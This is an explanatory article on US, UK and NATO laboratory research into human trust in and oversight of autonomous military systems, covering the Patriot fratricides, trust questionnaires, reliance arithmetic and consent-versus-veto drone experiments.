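# Military laboratory research on trust in autonomous systems and human-autonomy teaming

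## The laboratories and the problem they set out to study

Military researchers who study trust in autonomous systems examine when soldiers, sailors and aircrew rely on machines that act partly on their own, and whether that reliance is justified. Operators can waste a good system by ignoring it, or kill the wrong people by accepting the output of a bad one. Four bodies have done much of this work since the early 2000s: the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the US Army Research Laboratory, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and the Human Factors and Medicine panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization.

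The US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing aircrew. Patriot's software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that American Patriot units made eleven engagements in that phase of the war, and that the other nine hit real ballistic missiles. Eleven engagements are too few to give a dependable error rate, but the two losses led to an inquiry.

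In 2004 the Army's chief of air defence artillery, who suspected "unwarranted trust in automation" among the crews, asked the laboratory to investigate. Hawley's team agreed that the crews had relied on the machine without questioning it, but traced the habit to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers had automated every function they could, leaving the crew to monitor the system and overrule it if necessary, and training had emphasised rote drills. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view. MIT Technology Review quoted its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, an arrangement suited to heavy missile attack.

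After the shootings, some units took the opposite approach and kept their launchers in standby so that Patriot could not fire before the crew had taken a second look. Hawley thought this was a poor fix, presumably because a launcher in standby is slower to fire at a real missile. The Army then added a control called Weapon Safe, which kept the launchers ready but required the operator to approve each engagement.

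### Trust, reliance and the machines in question

The laboratories took their basic definition of trust from university research. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in the journal *Human Factors*, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is vulnerable and the outcome uncertain. The agent could be a person or a machine. In later military work, "agent" usually means software, or a robot run by software, that plans or acts on the operator's behalf.

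Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force laboratory, started from an older definition in management research. His briefing *Human-Machine Trust Research* (Lyons, 2015) described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of others whom one can hardly monitor. For most purposes the two definitions are equivalent, and trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See would have objected to the word "willingness", since they treated trust as an attitude, which comes one step earlier in a chain from beliefs to attitude to intention to behaviour. They made this distinction because workload, self-confidence and shortage of time can all break the chain after trust has formed. A pilot who trusts the autopilot, for example, may still have no time to engage it.

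Reliance, the behaviour at the end of that chain, means accepting the machine's action, using the machine or letting it run without interfering, whatever the person feels. A Patriot crew that lets an automatic engagement run is relying on Patriot, even if everyone in the van is uneasy. Researchers therefore have to measure trust and reliance separately, and a questionnaire about one is weak evidence of the other.

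Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do in a given situation. Lee and See represented it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. They added that trust has good resolution if it rises and falls noticeably with the machine's capability, and functional specificity if the operator distinguishes between the machine's functions and modes instead of trusting or distrusting the whole. These distinctions mattered with Patriot because, even with the same equipment, trust that would have suited a barrage of ballistic missiles was too high when coalition aircraft were in the sky.

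Lee and See used the terms misuse and disuse for the behaviour that goes with poorly calibrated trust. Misuse is relying on automation when reliance is not warranted, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. A possible military case of disuse comes from the F-16 fighter, which has an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Lyons (2021) reported in *Trust Research in AFRL* that some units at first flew with the system off. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how well it then worked in the flying they were doing, for instance in close formation. Judging whether trust is well calibrated requires independent knowledge of what the machine can do, in addition to observing whether people rely on it.

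Automation and autonomy differ in degree. Automation carries out operations that its designers fixed in advance, like an autopilot that holds an altitude. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose how to pursue a goal without step-by-step instruction, as when a drone plans its own route round a radar it has just detected. Much of the early literature uses the word "automation" for both. Lee and See, for example, define it as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

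Either kind of machine changes the operator's job. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer that came out of the Patriot inquiry, describes the new job as supervisory control, in which people set goals, monitor and intervene while machines carry out the task from moment to moment. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had developed the idea for spacecraft, which are too far away for a controller on Earth to steer in real time. The solution was to put some of the control intelligence on board. Dstl has since demonstrated a modern case, a swarm of more than 20 drones doing different tasks under very few operators.

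Supervising a machine is harder than it sounds. Hawley and colleagues named two common failures: operators' skills decay when the machine does the work, and operators lose situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and project what comes next. A Patriot operator, for example, must notice a new track on the screen, recognise it as an aircraft returning home, and foresee where it will be in a minute. An icon on a display helps only with the first step. Hawley and colleagues also cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even motivated people struggled to watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Operators whose only duty is to catch a machine's rare mistakes have the same kind of task.

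### From the electronic co-pilot to the trust workshops

Engineers had faced the question before the Army had to confront it with Patriot. In 1986 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force began Pilot's Associate, an attempt to give the pilot of a single-seat fighter a set of cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. These systems were meant to assess threats, track the state of the aircraft and propose plans. The US Army began a version for helicopters in the 1990s.

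Researchers from the American, British and German air forces studied the human side in the Human-Electronic Crew workshops, which began in 1988. The first workshop's title was a question about whether the human and the electronic crew member could work together, and by 1994 the title was "Can we trust the team?" Much of the later programme addressed these two questions, which were raised when aircraft computers could do far less than their designers hoped.

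The Air Force laboratory began a dedicated research programme on trust in 2009. Lyons's 2021 overview lists the workshops that organised it. The earliest concerned trust in cyberspace and the vulnerabilities that trust creates. A 2010 workshop covered how to measure trust, and a 2012 workshop on autonomous systems brought together 40 experts from universities, industry and government and led to a round of grants. A workshop on human-agent teams followed in 2015. That year Lyons described an operational problem with the same two sides as Patriot's. Intelligence analysts resisted new automated tools, but people could become complacent when they did accept automation.

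Funding and high-level attention grew together. In 2016 the Air Force gave the contractor SRA International $7.5 million to study the "trust calibration process" among pilots, analysts and maintenance crews until March 2023, according to Defense One's *Air Force explores trust issues among human-robot teams*. The Defense Science Board published a study of autonomy the same year that identified six barriers to trust. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021), a briefing from the Army laboratory, highlighted several of them: people could not easily observe, predict, direct or audit what autonomous systems did, and people and machines had little mutual understanding of their common goals. By then, interest had moved from single operators working with single machines towards human-autonomy teaming, in which people and machines have their own roles but work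 interdependently towards a shared goal.

### The four bodies

The Air Force Research Laboratory serves the US Air Force and Space Force, and its research ranges from basic science to advanced technology development. Trust research developed in two parts of the laboratory. The 711th Human Performance Wing, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, employed Lyons and other psychologists who ran experiments and surveyed pilots. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funds basic research in universities, companies and the laboratory itself, and has a portfolio called Trust and Influence. The office earlier described the portfolio's goal as high-performing human-machine teams "through properly calibrated trust". It has since described the portfolio as covering how people establish, maintain and repair trust in machines and in each other, along with the science of social influence.

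Lyons also listed trust work in six other directorates of the laboratory, on subjects such as networked munitions and robust machine learning. In that work, "trust" often meant engineering assurance, or evidence that a system behaves as specified, and had little to do with people's attitudes toward the system. The two are connected in principle, since people need reliable information about a machine to calibrate their trust in it, but different people study them.

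In April 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory merged eleven organisations into seven, its largest reorganisation in nearly 30 years. According to *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage* (2026), the wing's human effectiveness projects moved into a new Foundational Technology Directorate, alongside the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the former materials directorate. The wing continues, with a focus on human performance and training. The trust experiments have probably moved with the human effectiveness projects, which would put them closer to basic science and, on paper, further from the directorates that develop aircraft and command systems. The Office of Scientific Research still lists Trust and Influence in its 2026 call for proposals.

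The Army Research Laboratory describes itself as the Army's only fundamental research laboratory. Its Human Research and Engineering Directorate produced the Patriot studies, and its psychologists later worked on how robots and planning software should explain their actions to soldiers. The directorate no longer appears as a separate unit on the laboratory's *Who We Are* page, which lists three parts: the Army Research Office, which funds outside scientists; the Army Research Directorate, which does in-house work; and a business directorate.

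Both American laboratories went through these changes in a bad period for staffing. A 2026 Pentagon review of defence research found that the department's designated science laboratories had lost about 14 percent of their workforce after a hiring freeze and a deferred-resignation scheme. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* reported that the reviewers called much of the loss "indiscriminate" and found no case for merging or closing laboratories. Research on how trust develops over months or years is vulnerable to such losses because it depends on keeping the same specialists.

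Dstl is the British defence ministry's own science organisation. The government created it in 2001, when it part-privatised the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, and Dstl now employs around 4,800 people, according to its *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026). Its work ranges from nerve agents to lasers. Trust falls under robotics and autonomy. Dstl's *Robotics and autonomous systems* guidance lists human-machine teaming and "consent, trust and confidence" among its areas of expertise in that field. Dstl also buys research from industry and works with the armed forces on trials. In 2020, soldiers and aircrew spent two weeks on Salisbury Plain using air and ground robots alongside their usual equipment. Since the defence reforms of 2025, Dstl has been part of the National Armaments Director Group, which brings science, procurement and support under one head. The UK Ministry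 of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group* page places Dstl in the innovation branch, with the body that funds new suppliers.

NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel is a committee with no laboratory of its own. It sets up groups of researchers from member countries, who bring their national work and usually write a joint report after about three years. Its topics vary widely. A list of planned activities from the Turkish Ministry of National Defence includes advanced tourniquet techniques, mental fatigue, and an exploratory team on meaningful human control. Meaningful human control is people's ability to make informed, timely choices that shape what a system does, and to answer for the result. The panel can compare and standardise what national laboratories have found, but it cannot oblige any country to change what it buys or how it trains.

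### From a grant to a weapon programme

The US defence budget sorts research and development by stage, and the stage largely determines who pays and what counts as success.

| Stage | Typical product | Example from trust research |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research ("6.1") | A published finding | How people judge a robot that breaks faith with them |
| Applied research ("6.2") | A method or design for a military use | Trust in drone swarms |
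| Advanced technology development ("6.3") | A prototype that troops can try | A control station in a field exercise |
| Development and procurement ("6.4" onwards) | Equipment with a requirement, a budget and a test plan | A collision-avoidance system in a fighter fleet |

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funds basic research through small grants, typically $100,000 to $300,000 a year for three years, and expects them to produce fundamental knowledge. Applied projects need a customer. Lyons's list for 2021 set the laboratory's tasks beside the organisations that might use the results, including the F-35 programme office and a Pentagon safety office. After the prototype stage, a programme office takes over from the scientists, writes requirements, hires a contractor and arranges tests. Under reforms that began in 2025, portfolio acquisition executives oversee groups of related programmes,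 and the Air Force laboratory has set up cells to link its research to their schedules.

A finding can stall at any of these points. An experiment may show that operators do better when a display gives the machine's reasons, but it may change nothing if no programme office writes such a display into a contract. The Air Force laboratory's spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon’s Innovation Reform Effort*, that the new structure would track how long technology takes to mature and how fast it reaches programme offices. Those measures poorly capture findings about people, such as a result about overtrust, because these reach the force as a line in a requirement or a change in training rather than as technology.

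Ideas also do not always move through the budget categories in order. In a January 2026 memorandum, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that the Pentagon acted "as if technology matured on a predictable conveyor belt". The Patriot work supports him on that point. A weapon already in service failed, a general asked psychologists why, and their answer led to changes in the weapon. Some of their recommendations were followed more than others. Weapon Safe was added to the system, and units gained access to extra training equipment. Hawley's team had thought it more important to change the teaching itself, through deliberate practice under expert instructors, and to keep crews in post for the years that expertise takes. In 2011, Hawley reported little follow-up on the teaching and a personnel system that still moved people on too soon.

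## How the laboratories measure trust

Researchers cannot directly observe a person's willingness to depend on a machine, so they infer it from what people say about the machine, what they do with it, and how their eyes, hearts and brains respond while they use it.

### Questionnaires

Most studies rely on questionnaires, which are cheap and easy to adapt. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the State University of New York at Buffalo, often called the Jian scale, as the most widely used. The Air Force laboratory's Human Effectiveness Directorate sponsored the scale, which predates the Patriot losses. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues set out the method in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and a journal version followed in 2000.

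Earlier questionnaires were based on their authors' theories of trust, and the Buffalo group wanted one based on data. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped choose 96 words connected with trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Thirty more students compared 30 of the words in all 435 possible pairs. The researchers then ran a cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar items, and wrote a statement for each of the 12 clusters they found for trust in machines. The cluster of "cruel" and "harm", for instance, became a statement that the system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome.

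Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust and seven express trust, if "I am familiar with the system" counts as trust. The standard scoring reverses the answers to the five distrust statements and combines all 12 answers into one number.

The students in the Buffalo studies judged words, which the researchers later turned into statements, and none of them rated an actual machine. Jian and colleagues acknowledged that the scale still needed validation, and suggested testing whether people rely less on an automated system and rate it lower as it deteriorates. Researchers widely adopted the scale without waiting for such a test.

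Later work found problems with the single score. The Buffalo group had treated trust and distrust as opposites because the students' ratings of words for the two correlated at about −0.95. But those ratings concerned the meaning of words, and a person's feelings about a particular machine can be mixed. At the Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Fiore and colleagues pooled 503 completed forms from 91 people in six of the laboratory's studies for *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (2024). In all six, people worked with software to identify targets and supervised a simulated vehicle. The answers fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. After reverse scoring, the two groups correlated at 0.56 across all the forms and at 0.69 when each person counted only once, whereas true opposites would have correlated at close to 1.

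Some of this split may come from the wording. The five distrust statements are all negative and come first, and people sometimes answer negative statements differently regardless of how they feel about the subject. The analysis also showed that parts of the scale are redundant. Answers to "the system is dependable" and "the system is reliable" correlated at 0.90. The familiarity statement fitted poorly, which is unsurprising, since people can be very familiar with a machine they distrust.

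Wright and colleagues recommended scoring trust and distrust separately, and showed the difference this makes in an experiment with 20 people. A single score combining the two was significantly lower when participants had to fill in gaps in the software's reasoning themselves than when the software filled them in. With separate scores, trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50 and distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55. Neither change was statistically significant, though the fall in trust only narrowly missed the usual threshold. This suggests, though only weakly, that participants were less confident in the software without being clearly more suspicious of it.

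The form may also push answers upwards. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original scale was skewed towards positive ratings. A high average is therefore weak evidence that users trust a system, although the bias matters less when researchers use the same form to compare two versions of a system. Researchers also reword the statements to suit their own machines, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) points out that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure.

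Kristin Schaefer, who later worked at the Army Research Laboratory, developed a questionnaire specifically for robots, reducing 172 candidate items to 40. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully, follow directions or "know the difference between friend and foe". Their answers produce a trust score between 0 and 100, and they can complete the form both before and after working with the robot. Some items, such as "lifelike" and "friendly", have little to do with whether anyone should depend on the machine. Schaefer also described a 14-item version, but *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), a review in the HRI Scale Database, finds only 11 of those items in the published text.

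That database, hosted by George Mason University, checks questionnaires for research on robots against 13 points of good practice. Schaefer's met four, and the database's page on the Jian scale lists it as meeting six. Neither original publication defined trust or reported a test of reliability (whether the scale gives consistent results). The reviewers judged each questionnaire by what its author reported in one publication, so a low score does not prove that the questionnaire works badly. Schaefer, for example, had run two experiments to validate hers.

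Researchers have since written more specialised questionnaires. They include the nine-item TOAST, which measures understanding of a system separately from confidence in its performance, and the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation's survey for soldiers on armed systems.

### What raises and lowers the scores

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, tried to establish what trust depends on. The Army Research Laboratory funded the first, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). It collected 29 studies of robots, of which ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), led by Schaefer, a co-author of the first, covered automation of all kinds and drew 164 experimental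 effects from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16.

The table gives the average results. A correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect one. The experimental effects are differences between groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Influence on trust | Robots, 2011: correlation | Robots, 2011: experiments | Automation, 2016: correlation | Automation, 2016: experiments |
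|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | Too few data | Too few data |

Hancock and colleagues found that factors related to the machine had the strongest association with trust in both correlational studies and experiments. They divided these factors into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality and physical closeness. In the correlational studies, performance correlated with trust at 0.34 and attributes at only 0.03. The gap was narrower in the experiments, where the effect sizes were 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes.

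The rest of the ranking is less secure. In 2011 the environment, which included the task and the team, ranked second, and the operator's characteristics seemed to have almost no effect. Five years later the effect of human factors in experiments was nearly as large as the machine's, and there were too few data to calculate an effect for the environment. The early result for human factors came from only two experiments, so it probably reflected a lack of research more than a lack of influence. The experimental figure for robot performance also came from only two studies, although they agreed closely. The 2011 paper is inconsistent about the environment, because its text describes the correlation as indistinguishable from zero while its table of results gives a range of 0.02 to 0.20.

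The averages also combine very different results. Sampling error accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation among the 2011 correlations, so most of the differences between studies were probably real. Many of the studies concerned sociable or household robots, and it is doubtful how well their results apply to a soldier under fire. Nearly all of them measured trust only once, by questionnaire, after people had finished interacting with the robot. The 2011 ranking therefore covers factors that affect stated trust, and it may not hold for reliance.

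### Behaviour and the arithmetic of calibration

To measure reliance, researchers record whether operators accept, check, reject, override or ignore a machine's advice, and how long they take. They usually interpret quick acceptance as high trust and early intervention as low trust. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted a robot less intervened sooner.

Behaviour also has causes other than trust, including the shortage of time and the self-confidence that Lee and See described. Checking a machine is a poor sign of distrust when doing so has no downside. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adds that it can be sensible to rely on a machine that performs worse than the operator if this frees the operator for something more important.

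Researchers also can't interpret how often an operator accepts a machine's advice unless they know when the machine was right. Suppose a machine is right in 80 cases out of 100, and the operator accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is 88 percent, which looks reasonable for a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, even though the operator accepted 60 percent of the wrong answers.

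Counting the machine's right and wrong answers separately gives a different result. Under-reliance, the share of right answers that the operator rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that the operator accepts, is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent.

The operator rejects eight wrong answers and four right ones. If the operator corrects all eight errors but replaces the four right answers with wrong ones, the two together get 76 + 8 = 84 cases right, four more than the machine alone. If the operator notices the eight errors but cannot correct them, the total falls to 76, below the machine's own 80.

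Overall acceptance hides all this because very different operators can share the same figure:

| Operator | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 76 | 12 | 88% | 5% | 60% | 84 |
| Better at spotting errors | 80 | 8 | 88% | 0% | 40% | 92 |
| Spots no errors | 68 | 20 | 88% | 15% | 100% | 68 |

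These calculations require someone to know the right answer in every case, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible on operations. They also require enough errors to count. If an operator accepts 12 of a machine's 20 wrong answers, the operator's true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. A machine that is right 99 percent of the time would produce one error in 100 cases, which is far too few to estimate that rate. Trials of more accurate machines therefore have to be longer, unless the experimenters plant errors.

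Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. The National Academies cite conflicting findings on whether it helps, and note that calibration makes no difference when the person's and the machine's performance are highly correlated. If both tend to fail on the same cases, an operator who correctly doubts the machine is likely to get those cases wrong too. The National Academies also argue that measuring whether people accept or reject a machine's output suits narrow, fixed roles better than teamwork. For teams, they propose measuring cooperation, such as whether one member gives up time or resources to help another.

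### Ratings during the mission

A questionnaire at the end of a mission gives one number for a period in which trust may have risen and fallen several times, but stopping the mission to ask more often disrupts the work. Beth Hartzler, a contractor's scientist who works with the Air Force laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, and four colleagues tested an alternative in which people rated their trust while they worked (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*).

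Twenty-eight people, 11 of them with military service, supervised simulated drones searching for tornado survivors in Houston. Each completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. Software suggested routes for delivering supplies, and every three minutes the experimenters switched between good and poor routes without telling the participants. A poor route might take a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could open a suggestion to inspect the route before deciding. They could also respond without opening any, by rejecting the whole list or by clicking "accept", which made the software choose a listed route at random. They could press a key at any time to raise or lower their trust rating on a five-point scale, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating.

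Participants inspected 81 percent of the sets of suggestions. When they did, they accepted 71 percent of the good routes and 26 percent of the poor ones, so they could tell the difference, but not reliably. Some of their refusals of good routes may have been sensible rather than a sign of under-reliance, because the software calculated each route from the drone's position at that moment and did not update it as the drone flew on. Accepting a suggestion late therefore sent the drone back to where it had been.

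During the first three minutes of a mission, the live trust ratings averaged slightly higher with good suggestions (2.98) than with poor ones (2.66). Hartzler and colleagues concluded that people could rate their trust with little disruption to the task. But participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud, and the reminders may have added to their workload. For field use, the researchers suggested a simpler choice between trust and no trust.

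### Eyes, heart and brain

Researchers hope to infer trust from physiological signals, which they can record without interrupting anyone. Eye trackers record where people look and how wide their pupils are, wrist sensors record heart rate and the skin's electrical activity, and electrodes record the brain's response to what a machine does. A pilot who keeps looking back at an autopilot's display, for instance, may not trust the autopilot. But these signals also change with workload, excitement and fatigue, and pupil width changes with the brightness of the screen.

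Scielzo and Lin (2025) ran into practical and theoretical problems in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, a study paid for by their employer, the simulator company CAE. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. Software used the aircraft's sensor data to score how likely each of five radar tracks was to be a real target rather than a decoy. In some missions the scores were misleading.

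The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and experimenters lost more data through mistakes, so only the pilots' heart readings were usable. The pilots learned during the mission whether they had identified a track correctly, and Scielzo and Lin compared their heart rates around those moments with their heart rates during the rest of the mission. The difference was tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations, and was probably statistically significant only because there were so many readings. Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because learning that they had just attacked a decoy can affect pilots' heart rates for reasons other than trust.

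Gaze may be more promising. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme assessed pilots' trust in software that flies a fighter by tracking their eyes and their use of the controls. In 2024 another group trained a preliminary model to classify trust from operators' gaze, using the live ratings from Hartzler's drone experiment as the correct answers. A model trained this way can at best predict how operators would have rated their trust. Operators would no longer need to be prompted for ratings, but the model would reproduce any faults in the ratings it was trained on.

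### The gap between stated trust and reliance

Lee and See's chain from belief to behaviour gives reasons to expect a gap between what people say and what they do, and the simulator studies give some idea of its size. Hartzler and colleagues compared participants' latest trust ratings with how they handled 749 sets of suggestions. People accepted suggestions unread more often when their ratings were high, but the overall association between ratings and handling was 0.26, on a scale where 0.1 conventionally counts as small and 0.3 as medium. This estimate is uncertain because participants accepted suggestions unread only 23 times, and the 749 responses came from 28 people, so they were not independent. The ratings had no meaningful correlation with how well the missions went.

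In the F-16 simulator, live trust ratings followed the quality of the software, averaging 3.82 in missions with good or initially good advice and 2.37 in the others. They did not significantly predict how much of the advice a participant followed. A score based on Schaefer's questionnaire, which participants filled in after each mission, was a better predictor. Its correlation with the amount of advice followed was 0.48, which means the two measures shared about 23 percent of their variation. The true link between trust and reliance is probably weaker, because accurate software would have raised both the questionnaire scores and the number of recommendations people followed, even if neither influenced the other.

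Trust questionnaires appear to predict outcomes far better when those outcomes are also measured by questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues ran two online studies, each with 270 Americans, who read short descriptions of products such as a self-driving car and then completed the Jian scale. In the first study, a statistical model that included the trust score explained more than 70 percent of the variation in stated intention to use the product, and trust was the only significant predictor. Participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about products they had only read about. The team also offered a three-item version of the scale for studies that need frequent measurements, and tested it against stated intentions too.

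The studies used different questionnaires and tasks, so the difference between 70 and 23 does not measure the size of the gap. But the direction of the gap fits Hartzler's explanation that most questionnaires record beliefs about how trustworthy a machine is, while behaviour also depends on risk, workload and confidence in one's own ability. No participant in these experiments faced real danger, and it is hard to know whether danger would widen or close the gap. The most direct way for a programme office to test whether crews will accept a machine's mistakes is to expose them to mistakes and count how many they accept.

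## Dividing authority between operator and machine

An operator's chance of stopping a machine's mistakes depends partly on whether the machine must wait for an answer. When software suggests a target and waits, the operator can reject it, but when it marks the target and continues, the operator can stop an error only if they happen to be watching. Since about 2000, the laboratories have used one basic kind of experiment to compare these arrangements.

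In a typical experiment, a volunteer at a simulated control station supervises several uncrewed vehicles, usually drones that fly themselves on a search. Software proposes routes or task assignments, or labels objects in the camera images, and the volunteer responds to its output while handling other work, such as radio calls. The experimenter varies how much the software may do without the volunteer's consent, how often it is wrong, and how many vehicles the volunteer supervises. The usual outcomes are task success, trust, situation awareness and workload. Most studies measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure and effort.

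### A ladder of authority

Most of these experiments take their levels of automation from a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The examples below use a hypothetical drone whose route passes within range of a newly discovered enemy radar.

| Level | What the machine does | Example | Common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator plots a new route by hand | Manual control |
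| 2 | Offers every option | It lists all the routes round the radar | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the best three | |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a route | Advice |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It flies the route after a click | Management by consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It flies the route in 30 seconds unless the operator objects | Management by exception |
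| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It turns, and reports the turn | Often also called management by exception |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | It turns, and answers questions | |
| 9 | Informs the person if it chooses to | It turns, and may report it | |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It turns, and takes no instructions | Full autonomy |

Although levels 6 and 7 share a name, experiments at level 7 with map labels provide little evidence about vetoes over weapons. An operator can correct a wrong label after the software has entered it on a map, but nobody can recall a missile that has hit its target.

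Each level also describes a single decision, but a real system makes many. In the Army Research Laboratory report *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) consider filtering information a good candidate for automation, but think a person should usually oversee the choice of an action with serious consequences. They make exceptions for collisions and other cases where there is no time to ask. A missile defence system can combine both arrangements, letting the operator override it until a critical moment and then firing by itself.

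### Consent against exception

Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper ran an influential early experiment for the Air Force, published in 2002. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The software was always right for half of them and right 95 percent of the time for the other half. Management by consent produced the best performance. The likely reason, given in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), is that manual control left operators with all the work, while management by exception left them too little involved to notice when something went wrong.

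The 2002 study tested only six people at each level of accuracy, which is weak evidence for a design rule. Rebensky and colleagues ran a larger test with Air Force funding. Their 41 participants were mostly young adults, and more than half had no experience with drones. Each flew four five-minute missions with four drones, looking for soldiers along several roads and then choosing a road free of enemies for a convoy. The drones photographed soldiers, and each soldier had to be labelled friendly, neutral or enemy. In the manual condition, the participant chose the label. In the advice condition, the software suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one. In the consent condition, the software filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the software both filled in the label and confirmed it. In each mission the drones missed two targets,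 and in the three assisted conditions the software mislabelled two more.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder level | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

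Consent and veto both produced higher accuracy and lower workload and distress than manual control and advice, and the differences were statistically significant. At the error rates the experimenters set, the software alone would have labelled about 84 percent of the targets correctly, roughly the same as people who did all the labelling themselves. People and software together labelled about 89 percent correctly.

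The choice between consent and veto is harder. Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent, because participants corrected the fewest wrong labels under veto and spotted fewer of the targets that the drones had missed. This fits the 2002 result. But consent and veto did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, workload or distress, and one participant accounts for the difference in wrong roads. The missions also lasted only five minutes, which is hardly long enough for anyone to become bored with approving correct labels. An operator who has approved 200 in a row may click without looking, and consent then protects no better than a veto.

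Participants rated advice less effective than doing the job by hand, even though it offered the same information as consent. Several complained that they still had to categorise every picture. The wording may also have mattered, since under advice the software reported what a drone "thinks" a soldier is, while under consent it reported what the drone had "marked". Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the team had dropped six people whose trust ratings or behaviour were far from the average, which may have made a difference harder to find.

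More automation does not always save time either. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes follow-up experiments that the Air Force laboratory and its contractor Ball Aerospace ran between 2008 and 2013. In the first, people supervising one or three drones took longer to choose routes when automation was high, because they stopped to check the imperfect software's work. In a later experiment, by contrast, participants missed a bad route after highly automated software had given them a run of good ones. The software's reliability affected their performance less when it did less of the work.

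### A veto without expertise

On the ladder, the Patriot crews of 2003 worked under management by exception, with the power to veto an engagement. Hawley's study found that this veto was of little use to crews whose rote drills had not given them the expertise to question the machine. To use it well, they needed to recognise that a track the software had classified as a missile was behaving like an aircraft, and to be confident enough to stop the engagement with very little time to think.

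Participants in the drone experiments had a much easier job than a Patriot crew. They knew that the software was wrong about one time in ten, and they could look at the photograph. The Patriot crew had only a symbol on a screen, produced by the same system whose accuracy was in doubt. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how well people oversee these systems, at least where operators have no independent view of the target.

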